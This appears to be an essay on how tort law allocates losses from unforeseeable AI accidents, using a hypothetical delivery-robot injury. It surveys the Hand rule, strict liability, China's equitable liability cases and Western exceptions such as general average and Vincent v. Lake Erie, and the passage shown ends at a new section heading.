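# Sharing losses from AI harms nobody could foresee, and the effect on safety investment

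## Who bears a loss when nobody is at fault?

Tort law decides when someone who causes harm must pay for it. Most tort cases depend on whether someone was careless, for example by reading a phone while driving. But some accidents happen even though everyone took proper care, and the losses are just as large. These losses may fall on the injured person, the party whose activity caused the harm, an insurer or the state, or a court may divide them. Lawyers were arguing over this choice long before computers existed. AI makes it more pressing because engineers train AI systems on examples instead of writing out their behaviour rule by rule, so even a very careful engineer cannot list in advance everything a system will do.

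Suppose a company builds and runs a knee-high wheeled robot that delivers groceries along the pavement. The company has tested the robot at length, meets every applicable standard and keeps a remote operator on duty. One evening the robot encounters an unusual combination of wet paving, low light and a shop's moving sign. Its software classifies an occupied stretch of pavement as empty, and it swerves into a woman who is paying ordinary attention as she walks. She breaks a hip, and her treatment and lost wages come to $100,000. Engineers find behaviour in the logs that nobody inside or outside the company had seen before. The company and the woman are both faultless parties, meaning each met every standard of care that the law set.

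Real disputes already come close to the hypothetical robot case. KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026) describes the claim of a parking attendant who alleges that a robot from Starship Technologies, a large operator, knocked her to the ground in 2023. In Tallinn, on 26 October 2026, a Starship robot entered a crossing against a red light, a bus driver braked hard, and up to nine passengers suffered injuries. The company said the robot misread the signal because of night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of the signals, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*. Wilkins's *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries* (2026) quotes its head of operations as saying, "Exceptional situations do occur." A court might well find carelessness in either incident.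 The hypothetical case assumes there was none, which leaves only the question of who should bear the loss.

### Negligence, strict liability and cause

Under a negligence rule, a party pays only if it took less care than the law requires. The best-known account of how much care that is comes from a sunken barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, loaded with flour, broke loose from a New York pier after two men from a tug had adjusted her lines. She drifted against a tanker, whose propeller holed her, and she sank. Her attendant had been away for twenty-one hours. Had he been aboard, he would have noticed the leak, and tugs with pumps were close enough to keep her afloat. Was her owner careless in leaving her unattended? Judge Learned Hand, in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), answered that the duty of care depends on three quantities: the probability P that the barge breaks away,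 the size L of the resulting injury, and the burden B of adequate precautions. An owner who omits a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L,

that is, if the precaution would have cost less than the harm to be expected without it.

Suppose an extra sensor costs $50 per robot per year and would prevent a $100,000 accident that otherwise happens to one robot in a thousand each year. Then P × L is $100, more than the sensor costs, so a company that leaves it out is negligent. If the accident happens to only one robot in ten thousand, P × L is $10 and the company may leave the sensor out. Economists now usually state the test in terms of small increases in care. Faure, Visscher and Weber, in *Liability for Unknown Risks*, define optimal care as the point where a little more care would cost exactly as much as it saves in expected accident losses. Feldman and Kim, in *The Hand Rule and United States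 v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered*, argue that Hand's own test differed somewhat from the modern one. Hand did not calculate P × L when he decided the case. He concluded that somebody should have been on board during working hours because the January days were short and the harbour was busy with wartime traffic.

In the robot case, the company has already taken every precaution that passes the test. Nobody could have estimated P for the swerve, because nobody knew the risk existed. So the company is not negligent, and the woman bears the whole $100,000 loss.

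Strict liability reverses the result, because it makes a party pay for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless. The company therefore owes the woman $100,000 even though it tested carefully. Legal systems reserve strict liability for particular activities and for defective products, and some excuse a producer if no one could have discovered the defect at the time.

Both rules require causation, which courts usually test by asking whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. Conduct can meet this test even if it causes the harm indirectly. In Tallinn the robot never touched the passengers; they fell because the driver braked, and he braked because of the robot. But the accident also would not have happened if the woman had stayed at home that evening, so courts need a further test to limit liability. In negligence they use foreseeability, which means that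 a defendant is liable only for harm of a kind that a reasonable party in its position could have anticipated.

### Why the loss stays where it falls

In common-law countries, whose legal systems grew out of English law, the person who suffers a loss bears it unless some rule shifts it to someone else. Oliver Wendell Holmes gave the classic defence of this default in *The Common Law* (1881), where he wrote that "loss from accident must lie where it falls", even when a person caused the accident.

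Courts hold people liable for what they do but not for what their bodies do in a seizure. Holmes thought the only sensible reason for the difference is that a person who acts could have chosen otherwise and so avoided the harm. When nobody could foresee the harm, the person could not have chosen to avoid it, so the voluntary act is no better a ground for liability than the seizure. He also saw no benefit in making whoever acts bear the risk, since people have to act and the public generally profits when they do. Moving a loss takes courts and lawyers, and he did not want the state to start up that "cumbrous and expensive machinery" without a clear benefit. The state could become a mutual insurer against everybody's mishaps, but he thought private firms could sell insurance more cheaply. It could instead make people pay for every loss they cause, but he thought making a blameless person pay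 was no more just than forcing him to insure his neighbour against lightning.

Holmes also set out the opposing argument, that the person who chose to act should bear the loss that choice caused, because the injured person did nothing. This argument is stronger against the robot company than against the man in Holmes's example, who lifts a stick in self-defence and hits a stranger behind him. The man acts once, under attack, whereas the company sends out a fleet every day for profit and can be nearly certain of some accident, even if it cannot foresee this one. The public-benefit argument for leaving the loss with the injured person holds up better, at least if robots replace something more dangerous (the head of one robot company says that each delivery takes a car trip off the road). So does the argument from cost, because shifting a $100,000 loss from one careful party to another itself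 costs money, and that expense needs a justification.

### Three meanings of "unforeseeable"

Much confusion about AI accidents comes from using "unforeseeable" for three different situations. The danger may be unknown to the firm but known to others, it may be unknown to science, or everybody may know the type of failure but be unable to predict when and where the next one will occur.

A firm that did not know about a risk can still be at fault, because courts ask what it should have known as well as what it did know. In March 2026, two delivery robots from different companies crashed into glass bus shelters in Chicago within three days of each other. *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say* (2026), from the GRASP Lab, a robotics laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania, connects the crashes with research that engineers there did in 2025, including work on why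 clean glass is harder for a robot to detect than dirty glass. Neither company is on record as pleading ignorance of this, and the plea would probably not have helped. Faure and colleagues add that ignorance can still be a good excuse if finding out would have cost a particular party more than the knowledge was worth. That might protect a café owner who rents a single robot, but it is hard to see it protecting the manufacturer.

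The robot's swerve was a danger unknown to science, and in a negligence case this kind of ignorance excuses a company. But Faure and colleagues would not accept the excuse automatically, because a company often holds data about its own product that no outside scientist has. They argue that the company should pay if it could have uncovered the danger through research that was worth more than it cost. So we must also assume in the robot case that no such research would have revealed the swerve.

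Being unable to predict when a known type of failure will happen does not by itself excuse anyone. In the *Anna C* case, Hand assumed that "there are occasions when every vessel will break from her moorings". Nobody could have predicted the day, but the owner still had to have a man aboard. The same reasoning applies to a robot that misreads a traffic light or a chatbot that invents a court case. Developers know that these errors happen, and may even know roughly how often, but not which crossing or answer will go wrong. A company can still win such a case by showing that it took the precautions worth taking.

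Which of these categories an accident fits depends partly on how specifically it is described. Anybody could have foreseen that a robot might hit a pedestrian, but not that it would swerve because of a moving sign reflected in wet paving. Injured people will prefer the broad description and companies the narrow one. Common-law courts tend to ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, and don't require that anyone could have predicted the exact sequence of events. In the robot case, the company is not at fault under either description, because it had taken due care against collisions with pedestrians and could not have foreseen the swerve.

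Trained systems produce all of these situations because of how engineers make them. In a conventional program, someone writes the instruction to stop at a red light, and someone else can find it and check it. To train a system, engineers adjust a huge number of numerical settings until its outputs fit a set of examples. The system then usually works on scenes that resemble the examples. Nobody has specified its output for other scenes, and engineers can learn what it will be only by testing the system or studying its internal workings. Each company sees mostly its own failures, so knowledge of failures is spread across companies. Testing can measure how often a system fails at familiar tasks without showing which cases it fails on, and some combinations of circumstances first occur on the street.

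Even with a lot of experience, a company can be quite sure that failures are coming without being able to name any of them. Starship's fleet makes 100,000 road crossings a day, and the company trains its models on a record of about 200 million, according to estonia.ee's *Starship Technologies and Uber Eats launch autonomous delivery partnership*. Suppose there are a thousand different situations that each arise on average once in 200 million crossings. If crossings are independent, each situation has a 37 per cent chance of being absent from the record, so about 370 of them are missing. The fleet would meet any particular one about once in five and a half years, but it would meet one of the missing 370 every five or six days. The thousand is an invented figure, and most of these encounters would presumably end harmlessly.

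### Dividing what care leaves over

The residual loss is the loss that remains when all parties have taken due care. Before an accident it is an expected amount, in dollars per robot per year. After the accident in the robot case, it is the woman's $100,000. Negligence and strict liability each put the whole loss on one party, but it can also be split. The injurer's share, σ (sigma), is the fraction of the residual loss that falls on the party whose activity caused the harm. It is 0 under negligence, because a careful injurer pays nothing, and 1 under strict liability. Under a loss-sharing rule, σ is between 0 and 1. If σ is 0.3, the company pays $30,000 and the woman bears $70,000. Chinese courts have long divided some losses this way under a doctrine called equitable liability.

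The share σ applies only after everyone has passed the test of care, unlike the familiar practice of dividing a loss among careless parties. When the *Anna C* sank, the barge's owner, the tug's owner and the company that had chartered the tug each bore a third of the financial loss, and all three had been at fault. σ also describes only where the law first places the loss, which insurance and prices may then shift.

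Whether σ changes a party's behaviour depends on whether that behaviour is its care level or its activity level. The care level covers precautions that a court can check after an accident, such as sensors, maintenance and an operator on duty. The activity level is how much of the risky activity a party does, such as how many robots the company sends out or how often people walk where robots run. Courts consider whether the company ran the robot carefully, but they do not normally consider whether it sent out too many. Faure and colleagues therefore find that a careful injurer under negligence will do too much of the activity, because it does not pay for the extra accidents, and that only the party who finally bears the loss has reason to choose the right amount.

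### Finding failures and containing them

Safety spending on a system that may surprise its maker has one of two purposes. One is predictability, which means finding out how the system may fail through testing, research and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model. The robot company might simulate ten thousand streets in strange light. Such work turns an unforeseeable danger into a foreseeable one, though it does not prevent an accident by itself. Once the danger is foreseeable, P has a value and the company must take whatever precautions pass Hand's test.

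Investment in control pays for measures that limit the damage from any failure, foreseen or not, such as a low top speed, a stop button, or a spending cap for a software agent with access to a bank account. The two kinds of investment can overlap. After its crash in Chicago, Serve Robotics reprogrammed its robots to slow down around bus shelters, as the GRASP Lab article reports. The company was responding to one particular failure, but a slower robot also does less harm near a shelter if something else goes wrong. Control measures can fail too. The other Chicago robot had a remote operator, who in dim light chose a path that led through the shelter.

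Control also exposes a gap in Holmes's argument from choice. He held that nobody can avoid an evil that nobody can foresee. That is true of the swerve, but much less true of the broken hip. At a lower speed the same swerve might have caused only a bruise, and the company could have lowered the speed without knowing why the robot would swerve. A court can look up the robot's top speed afterwards and judge whether a lower one would have been worth its cost, so this part of control belongs to the care level. It would struggle to say how many months of research into strange lighting would have been enough.

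## How have Chinese courts split losses between faultless parties?

Until 2021, a Chinese court could have awarded the woman in the robot case part of her $100,000 without finding that the company had done anything wrong. The doctrine that allowed this, equitable liability, was in China's civil statutes for more than thirty years, alongside negligence and strict liability. Judges cited it in thousands of published decisions, which show how courts split losses when the law allows it but gives no formula.

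### Three versions of the rule

China's General Principles of the Civil Law, enacted in 1986, provided in Article 132 that where neither side had been negligent, "the parties may share civil liability in accordance with the actual circumstances". Article 24 of the Tort Liability Law, in force from July 2010, referred to sharing "the loss" instead of "liability", and called the parties a victim and an "actor". *Tort Law Heterodoxy in China* (2025), a study of about 10,000 judgments, points out that the word "actor" suggests a defendant pays only if his conduct contributed to the harm. Many judges made people pay without any such link. Since 1 January 2021 the rule has been Article 1186 of the Civil Code, which replaces "actual circumstances" with "the provisions of the law", so courts may now split a loss between faultless parties only where a specific provision authorises it.

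*Socialized Liability in Chinese Tort Law* (Liu, 2018) traces the idea of splitting losses between faultless parties to a draft provision for the German Civil Code, around 1900, that would have let courts order a faultless person to pay compensation according to the circumstances. German scholars found its vagueness intolerable, and it never became law. The Soviet civil code of 1922 included such a rule, under which courts were to consider both parties' wealth, but Soviet judges hardly used it, and it was obsolete by 1964. The Chinese drafters modeled their rule on Yugoslav law. Their leading member had published an article on that law in 1980 that presented the rule as a rejection of capitalist norms and traced liability in a modern technological society to "the occurrence of harm". Holmes, by contrast, thought harm alone was no reason to shift a loss.

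In 2010 a research group at the Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, published a handbook on the new statute. It wasn't binding, but lawyers relied on it. According to Liu, the group interpreted "actual circumstances" to make the parties' relative wealth the sole basis for dividing the loss. A well-off defendant should bear all of it if the injury had seriously damaged the victim's finances. A victim should bear all of it if he was richer than the defendant or had only a minor injury. A defendant with insurance should pay more. So the injurer's share, σ, could be anything from 0 to 1, and it depended heavily on who happened to get hurt.

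One appeal court in Beijing gave a fuller list of factors. A man refurbishing the ceiling of a flat had collapsed with a suspected stroke and later died, and his widow sued the flat's owner for about 270,000 yuan. The judges named the owner's conduct, the circumstances in which he acted, the size of the loss, the benefit he got from the victim, and the gap in wealth between them. They upheld an order that he pay 15,000 yuan, less than 6 per cent of the claim, on top of the 1,800 yuan he had already spent on hospital bills. Liu, who reviewed hundreds of Article 24 judgments, found such explanations rare.

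### Who had to pay

*Tort Law Heterodoxy in China* extends *Liability Beyond Law* (Stern, Liebman and colleagues, 2023). The researchers picked out the 9,485 decisions that cited Article 132 or Article 24 from 44.2 million that Chinese courts put online between 2013 and 2018. They sorted these into 71 themes with a topic model, which is software that groups documents by the words they share, and read examples from each theme. Judges often split losses without citing either article, so the team also searched for phrases such as "substantive justice". It also drew a random sample of 250 cases from each of three areas where it expected judges to care about fairness: child drownings, deaths after heavy drinking, and injuries at school. The team read 2,170 cases in all.

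Two patterns stood out, and neither appears in any statute. Under what the researchers call participant liability, people who took part in an activity together share the loss when one of them is hurt or killed. Space-based liability falls on whoever controls a place, such as a bar, school, hospital or workplace.

| | Child drownings | Deaths after drinking | Injuries at school |
|---|---|---|---|
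| Judgments with a known outcome | 225 | 227 | 217 |
| Court awarded something | 75% | 85% | 95% |
| Average award (yuan) | 118,274 | 143,720 | 81,800 |
| Plaintiff got less than half the claim | 82% | 85% | 40% |

This table does not give a reliable value for σ, because the courts found negligence in most of these cases, though often on thin grounds, such as a failure to supervise that the judgment never described. Claims are also an imperfect measure of losses, because plaintiffs can ask for more than they lost. The samples do show that courts seldom left a family with nothing, whatever they wrote about fault. This was true nationwide, although rural courts were slightly more generous than urban ones.

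Among the drowning judgments, 124 of the 126 that mentioned fairness or equity awarded money, compared with 44 of the 99 that did not. We can't infer from this gap how many families in the first group would have lost without the doctrine, because a judge who has already decided to compensate a family has good reason to mention fairness.

Published judgments have other limits. They omit cases that ended in mediation and disputes that the parties settled or withdrew, sometimes under pressure from the judge. Liebman (2020), in *Ordinary Tort Litigation in China*, estimates that courts post roughly 60 per cent of their decisions online. The reasons a judge publishes may also not be the ones that decided the case. The researchers therefore draw no conclusion about how often Chinese courts as a whole make faultless people pay.

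### Wasps, a fishpond and a bar

In September 2016 a group of retirees took a road trip to Zhumadian, in Henan province. The owner of the restaurant where they had lunch warned them about wasps. On a hike later that day, wasps stung a married couple, and both died. The court found no negligence and thought nobody could have anticipated the accident. But it ordered each defendant to pay the family 10,000 yuan, about $1,500, because the travellers had split the costs of the trip, which in its view made them a "temporary mutual self-assistance group". Courts applied the same idea to children. When a fifteen-year-old drowned in a river in Sichuan, the families of all four friends who had come with him had to pay. One of the friends had sat on the bank playing games on his phone, and his family had to pay 1,000 yuan.

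A mentally ill man named Zhang drowned in a fishpond owned by an agricultural company in Huludao, in north-east China. The trial court put most of the blame on his family but ordered the company to pay 20 per cent of the damages, roughly 65,000 yuan. On appeal, the judges held that the company was not at fault and that the claim against it had no legal basis. They still ordered it to pay 50,000 yuan, because Zhang had left elderly relatives and a young child. They were also annoyed that the company had backed out of a settlement by demanding a piece of land in return.

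Mr Song, a regular at the Latte Bar in Beijing, died after drinking heavily there one night in the mid-2010s. The staff called an ambulance and waited outside for it. The court found no negligence and no causal link between the staff's actions and his death, but held that the bar owed his parents 120,000 yuan "according to equitable liability principles" because it had profited from his business.

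None of these defendants caused the death, but the robot company did injure the woman, so its position is closer to that of a hydropower station in a case Liu describes. In July 2011 the station released water for routine maintenance. It had asked the maritime authorities to warn passing vessels, and it opened the locks gradually and sounded its horns, as state regulations required. The rising water still badly damaged a cargo boat belonging to a Mr Ou. The court rejected strict liability because releasing water was not on the statutory list of abnormally dangerous activities, and it rejected negligence because the station had taken every required measure. The station still had to pay 200,000 yuan, about $30,000, under Article 24.

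Courts have also made manufacturers and suppliers pay for injuries from products that were not found defective. *前民法典时代公平责任的适用* ("The application of equitable liability before the Civil Code"; Shi and Xie, 2019) collects 545 appeal judgments from 2008 to 2018. In one, a bottle that met the safety requirements for consumer goods broke suddenly and hurt somebody, and the court made its manufacturer bear half the loss. The case most like an accident with a trained AI system concerned a vaccine. The court accepted that vaccines develop through repeated experiment and that nobody can foresee how an unusual body will react to one. It found insufficient legal grounds to call the vaccine defective, but made the supplier share the loss because the injection had probably caused the injury.

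### The man who objected to smoking in a lift

In the best-known equitable liability case, an appeal court refused to apply the doctrine. On 2 May 2017, a doctor named Yang asked an older man named Duan to stop smoking in the lift of a block of flats in Zhengzhou. They argued for a few minutes. Duan, who had had heart bypass surgery ten years earlier, died of a heart attack soon after Yang left. His widow sued Yang. The district court found no necessary causal connection between the argument and the death and no fault on either side, but ordered Yang to pay 15,000 yuan as his share of the loss.

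Yang did not appeal. China Daily reported that he wanted to avoid more costs and more distress for the family. The widow appealed because she thought Yang was at fault and should pay more, but she lost both the appeal and the 15,000 yuan. According to Zhengzhou Daily (2018), the intermediate court held that Yang had stayed calm and that asking someone to stop smoking does not in itself kill him. The death had followed Yang's request, but the request was not its legal cause, so Article 24 did not apply. Appeal courts do not usually improve the position of a party who hasn't asked for it, but these judges did so because they thought the error harmed the public interest. In March 2018 the president of the Supreme People's Court cited the case in his annual report to the legislature as an example of judges setting standards for good conduct.

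The doctrine drew other complaints besides weak causation. Shi and Xie found judges treating it as a general duty of humanity, under which a serious loss was enough to make somebody nearby help pay. Judges also used it in contract disputes, and in traffic cases where the police could not work out what had happened. In those traffic cases, the court presumed that neither driver was at fault and usually split the loss in half. A careful driver who couldn't prove his care therefore paid the same as a careless one whose fault nobody could prove. Shi and Xie also object to using the doctrine in product cases, because the law already makes producers strictly liable for defects. Fault is irrelevant to such a claim, so a rule for faultless parties is unnecessary, and applying one makes the requirement of a defect pointless.

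Judges also applied the rule to people who were at fault. Chen Ke examined 100 tort judgments that cited it, and nearly half contained a finding of fault. Applying the rule in such cases can reduce what careless defendants pay. In September 2014 a nine-year-old in Henan drowned in a flooded river while walking home from school at lunchtime. The trial court found that the school had not caused the death and awarded 50,000 yuan for the parents' suffering. An appeal court ordered a retrial, where the judges found the school negligent for sending children out into a rainstorm without an adequate warning and raised the award to 90,000 yuan. *Tort Law Heterodoxy in China* suggests that courts may sometimes choose equitable liability to spare a defendant the larger sum. If so, the doctrine made careful defendants pay more, and careless ones less, than they would have paid without it.

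Critics also suspected courts of making parties pay because they had money. The evidence is mixed. Hospitals, schools and larger businesses did pay substantial sums, but in the drowning and drinking cases the researchers saw little sign that defendants were better off than the families suing them.

### Why judges did it anyway

The most practical defence is that many victims had no other source of help. Liebman, who studied 336 injury cases from one county in Hubei, describes a system with very limited social insurance, in which plaintiffs get at least some money in virtually every tort case. Compulsory motor insurance, for instance, paid at most 10,000 yuan towards medical bills. A court in Chongqing reasoned that "where there are damages, there should be remedies" when it made a school pay 40 per cent of the costs of a pupil who had hurt his arm practising the high jump, mostly through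 his own lack of skill. This is a good reason for someone to help the pupil, but a weaker reason for choosing the school, and no reason for choosing the boy on the riverbank, whose family had no more to do with the drowning than any other taxpayer.

Small awards make more sense as acknowledgment than as compensation, since a thousand yuan cannot make up for a child's death. The Sichuan court said the money was to "provide comfort" to the parents, and Stern and colleagues read many such orders as public recognition that something terrible had happened among people with ties to each other.

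Liu, less charitably, calls the doctrine "socialized liability" and argues that courts impose or withhold liability according to what social stability and confidence in the Communist Party require. He thinks the hydropower station paid because Mr Ou and his workers would probably have protested otherwise. He gives the same explanation for why the authorities have blocked claims against firms that were plainly at fault in some mass accidents. Stern and colleagues accept that stability matters but doubt that it explains everything, since judges also split losses in disputes that were never likely to cause protests. Neither side can settle this from the judgments, because a judge worried about unrest would be unlikely to say so in writing. Liu also objects that people who cannot tell where liability begins do not know how to avoid it, which is a problem whichever side is right.

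### When one of twenty families dropped the ashtray

On 11 May 2000 an ashtray fell from a block of flats in Chongqing and fractured the skull of Mr Hao, who was outside talking to a neighbour. He never recovered his speech. Twenty-two families lived in the building, and nobody could establish whose ashtray it was. Two families proved they had been out, and the court divided the loss equally among the other twenty.

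China later wrote this solution into statute, first as Article 87 of the Tort Liability Law and now as Article 1254 of the Civil Code. In China Justice Observer's English version, when an investigation cannot identify the person responsible, the users of the building who may have caused the harm have to compensate the victim, except those who can prove they did not do it. A person who drops an ashtray out of a window has been careless, so the loss here is usually not a residual loss. Nineteen innocent families pay because the court cannot identify the careless person.

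Unlike Article 24, this rule rewards keeping evidence, because anyone with good evidence of what happened pays nothing. Liu reports that some building managers installed cameras, while others collected money from residents for a compensation fund, though he gives no figures on how common either became. An accident involving several companies' software agents could raise the same problem if nobody could tell which agent had caused it, and detailed logs would then provide the evidence that cameras do in buildings. But Article 1254 covers only objects thrown or falling from buildings.

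### After the Civil Code

Lawmakers narrowed the general rule because, they explained in 2018, its vagueness had led courts to apply it too broadly, with poor social effects. To see whether judges complied, *Tort Law Heterodoxy in China* examines a second collection of cases, uploaded between 2018 and 2022, and finds 85 child drownings and 116 deaths after drinking that arose under the new Code.

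Families won some compensation in 64 of the drowning cases, or 75 per cent, the same rate as before. In the drinking cases the rate fell from 85 to 78 per cent. The courts' reasoning changed most. In 59 of the 64 successful drowning cases the court found negligence, sometimes by demanding precautions that few people would have thought of. In one case, a child had drowned in a rice paddy, and the court held that the field should have been fenced.

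Other judges continued to order payments from defendants they had declared not negligent, as in fifteen of the drinking cases. When a child drowned after an upstream power plant released water, as it did every day and as the villagers knew, the court found no negligence but awarded 40,000 yuan, citing the plant's profits and "the parties' ability to pay". The court reached the same result as the hydropower judgment, but without the article that had authorised it. One appeal court did reverse an award against a drinking companion, holding that fairness is not enough without a specific legal provision. The numbers are small and the collection comes from a commercial supplier, so the drop in the drinking cases may mean little. Still, there is no sign that rewriting the statute stopped the payments.

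### Could a firm have predicted its share?

A company running robots under the old rule could have predicted fairly safely that it would pay something, because it had caused the injury, made money from the activity, and was probably richer than the woman. The amount was harder to predict. In the appeal judgments that Shi and Xie collected, courts commonly ordered faultless defendants to bear half the loss, but sometimes 10, 20, 30 or 40 per cent. On her $100,000 loss, the company could have owed anywhere from $10,000 to $50,000. Sums also varied between similar cases. A hotel in Henan paid 20,000 yuan after a drunk guest died in his room, while a Beijing internet café paid 140,000 yuan after a customer died of an existing illness and staff did not notice the body until morning.

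Unpredictable shares in individual accidents matter less to a company with a large fleet and hundreds of accidents a year, provided it knows its average share. But the samples of drownings and drinking deaths do not provide that average, because they mix faultless defendants with negligent ones and mostly concern private individuals. A small firm that expects one serious accident in ten years could not rely on an average anyway.

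The company had limited control over its share of the loss. Of the Beijing court's five factors, only the defendant's conduct clearly reflects precautions, and the company could do little about its own profits or the victim's poverty. Under the Supreme People's Court handbook, buying insurance would even have raised its share. The company could still pay less at any given share by reducing the loss itself, for example with slower robots.

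On paper, Article 1186 has closed this route for AI accidents, because it requires a specific provision and the surviving provisions were written for other situations. Article 1190, for example, lets a court make a faultless person pay, according to his means, for harm he caused during a temporary loss of consciousness. That reverses Holmes's treatment of the man who has a seizure, but it would not cover a robot company whose software misreads a pavement. Before the Code passed, Chinese scholars disagreed about what the new wording would do. Some thought it effectively abolished equitable liability. Others welcomed it because it left the legislature to create new cases of sharing by statute. On the second view, China could adopt a sharing rule for AI accidents with a statute that need only say which accidents it covers and, ideally, what share is owed. Shi and Xie wanted to keep a general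 rule with stricter conditions, including a real causal link, because statutes always lag behind events and victims of new kinds of accident would get nothing in the meantime.

The drowning cases suggest that even without open loss sharing, victims may get something because a judge decides the company was negligent after all. In one respect this would be worse for the company than open sharing, because a firm that pays a share as a faultless party learns that its precautions were adequate. If a court says after the accident that there should have been a fence, a lower top speed, or another month of testing in the rain, the firm cannot tell whether it fell short of a real standard or the judge simply wanted the victim to be paid.

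## Do courts elsewhere split losses between faultless parties?

Outside China, a court would normally award the woman hit by the robot either her whole $100,000 or nothing. In 1878, for example, the House of Lords had to decide whether a linen manufacturer or an honest buyer should bear the loss of 250 dozen handkerchiefs, which a swindler had obtained from the manufacturer and sold to the buyer. Lord Cairns described choosing between two "perfectly innocent" parties as a disagreeable duty, in a speech reprinted in McKendrick's contract law textbook. He then applied the settled rules of property, and the buyer had to pay for all the handkerchiefs.

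The exceptions are mostly old and narrow, and several of them turn out to involve parties who were at fault.

### Jettison, ransom and collision

The oldest exception, general average, goes back to the ancient Mediterranean. When the master of a ship in danger deliberately sacrifices some of the property on board to save the rest, everyone with property at risk shares the loss in proportion to the value of their property. Shipping contracts now usually adopt the York-Antwerp Rules, which require the sacrifice to be extraordinary, reasonable and made for the common safety.

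Suppose a ship worth $600,000 is carrying $300,000 of machinery for one merchant and $100,000 of grain for another. In a storm the master throws all the grain overboard, and everything else arrives safely. The loss is 10 per cent of the $1 million at risk, so each owner bears 10 per cent of the value of its own property.

| Owner of | Value at risk | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ship | $600,000 | $60,000 |
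| Machinery | $300,000 | $30,000 |
| Grain | $100,000 | $10,000 |

The grain merchant therefore receives $90,000 from the other two. He bears the remaining $10,000 himself because otherwise he alone would come through the storm without a loss. The rule also lets the master jettison whatever is quickest to throw out, without worrying about whose it is.

A modern example is the *Longchamp*, a chemical tanker that Somali pirates seized in January 2009. The shipowners paid a ransom of $1.85 million, and they and the cargo owners agreed that it had to be shared between them. They went to the UK Supreme Court only over the ship's running costs during the negotiations, and in 2017 the court ruled that those had to be shared too.

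The parties to a general average claim are usually entirely faultless, but they share a loss that somebody chose to incur. If a wave had washed the grain overboard, the merchant would have borne the whole $100,000, even though nobody would have been more to blame. The robot's swerve, like the wave, saved nothing, so there is no rescued property whose value could determine each side's share.

Collisions between ships are closer to the robot case, and the law on them has moved away from splitting losses. Under the Rolls of Oléron, a medieval collection of sea judgments from western France, if a ship coming into harbour struck one at anchor and her crew swore that they had not done it on purpose, the two sides shared the damage equally. The reason given was that the owner of a worn-out ship might otherwise leave her in the way of a better one in the hope of full compensation. Lord Stowell rejected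 equal division for blameless collisions in *The Woodrop-Sims* (1815), saying that the loss stays with whoever suffers it. The Brussels Collision Convention of 1910 adopted the same rule for accidents and for collisions whose cause remains in doubt. Ships still share losses when both are at fault, in proportion to their faults, or equally if nobody can work out the proportions. Modern collision law therefore divides losses between careless parties, not between faultless ones. Leaving each side with its own damage is also less even-handed than it sounds if a robot has a scratched panel and a woman has a broken hip.

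### The steamship that stayed at the dock

A court can make a party that did nothing wrong pay for the whole loss. On 27 November 1905, the steamship *Reynolds* finished unloading at a dock in Duluth in a 50-mile-an-hour wind that was still rising. No tug would come out, so the crew kept the ship tied up, replacing each line as it frayed or broke. The waves threw the ship against the dock overnight and did $500 of damage. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transp. Co* (1910), a majority of the Minnesota Supreme Court agreed that the crew had shown good judgment and that nobody could reasonably have expected such a storm. The shipowner still had to pay the full $500, because the crew had deliberately saved the ship at the dock owner's expense.

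The injurer's share, σ, was 1. General average would lead to much the same result if it applied, since the ship was the only property the crew was trying to save. The majority added that if the lines had broken without negligence and the ship had drifted into another dock, her owner would have owed nothing. Two judges dissented. They called the damage an inevitable accident and thought that anyone who builds a dock and contracts with ships to use it takes the risk of storms. They also saw no reason why liability should depend on whether the crew had renewed the ropes.

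Under the majority's reasoning, the robot company would probably owe nothing, because the swerve looks more like a mooring line breaking than a crew replacing one. The answer might change if the software had steered into the woman to avoid a lorry, since the company would then have saved its robot by harming her. A court would have to decide whether a manoeuvre that no human chose or foresaw counts as deliberate.

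### A concert in an unsafe stadium

English law gives judges some discretion over losses when a contract is frustrated, meaning that an event neither side is to blame for has made it impossible to perform. Under the Law Reform (Frustrated Contracts) Act 1943, whoever paid in advance gets the money back, but the court may let the other side keep some of it to cover expenses if that seems just.

More than fifty years passed before a reported case depended on this power. Guns N' Roses were to play in Madrid on 4 July 1992, but on 30 June engineers reported that the stadium contained a dangerous type of cement, and the authorities closed it. No other suitable venue could hold the 44,500 ticket holders. The promoter had paid the band's company $412,500 and spent about $450,000 on preparations. The band claimed nearly $182,000 in expenses, including wages for its entourage. In the England and Wales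 High Court's *Gamerco SA v ICM Fair Warning (Agency) Ltd & Anor* (1995), Mr Justice Garland found most of these costs unproven and put the band's expenses at $50,000, the best estimate he could make.

He then considered three ways of using his discretion. He could let the band keep all its expenses, on the theory that people ask for advance payment to protect themselves against such losses. He doubted this, since they may only want protection against a customer going bankrupt. He could divide the loss equally, which he found attractive until he considered how unequal the two losses were. Or he could do whatever seemed just in all the circumstances, which he read the Act as allowing. He let the band keep nothing, so it bore its own $50,000 loss and the promoter bore its own $450,000 loss.

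This hardly split the loss. An equal division of the $500,000 would have required the band to pay the promoter $200,000 on top of returning the advance. Judges have no power to order that, because the Act lets them move the payee's expenses onto the payer but not the reverse. An earlier judge had said that the Act "is not designed to apportion the loss between the parties". A law journal note, *Frustration, Restitution and the Law Reform (Frustrated Contracts) Act 1943*, called the case a perfect illustration of how limited and arbitrary the Act is.

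The promoter and the band were faultless, and neither had contemplated the event that caused their losses. But the woman had no contract with the robot company and had paid it nothing, so the Act does not cover her.

### Children and unconscious drivers in Germany

The final German Civil Code dropped the broad fairness rule that later interested Soviet and Chinese lawyers but kept a small part of it in section 829. The Code excuses young children, unconscious people and people with a serious mental disorder from ordinary liability. Under section 829, such a person must still pay as far as fairness requires given both sides' circumstances, if the victim cannot recover from whoever was supposed to be supervising. The defendant keeps enough to live on and to support dependants.

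In 1957 the Federal Court of Justice applied the section to a driver who lost consciousness at the wheel. In 2016 it stressed that a defendant must pay only if fairness positively demands it, and held that voluntary liability insurance is not enough to create the claim. The Chinese handbook of 2010, by contrast, treated insurance as a reason to make a defendant pay more.

The unconscious driver is a faultless party. A five-year-old who throws a stone at somebody is different, because he has done something that would be wrongful in an adult, and the law excuses him for his age. Section 829 exists because an excuse meant to protect the weak should not leave a poor victim with nothing when the person excused is rich. A robot company does not need that protection. Its software may be no more blameworthy than a small child, but the software has no money to pay a victim.

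### Two hundred makers of one drug

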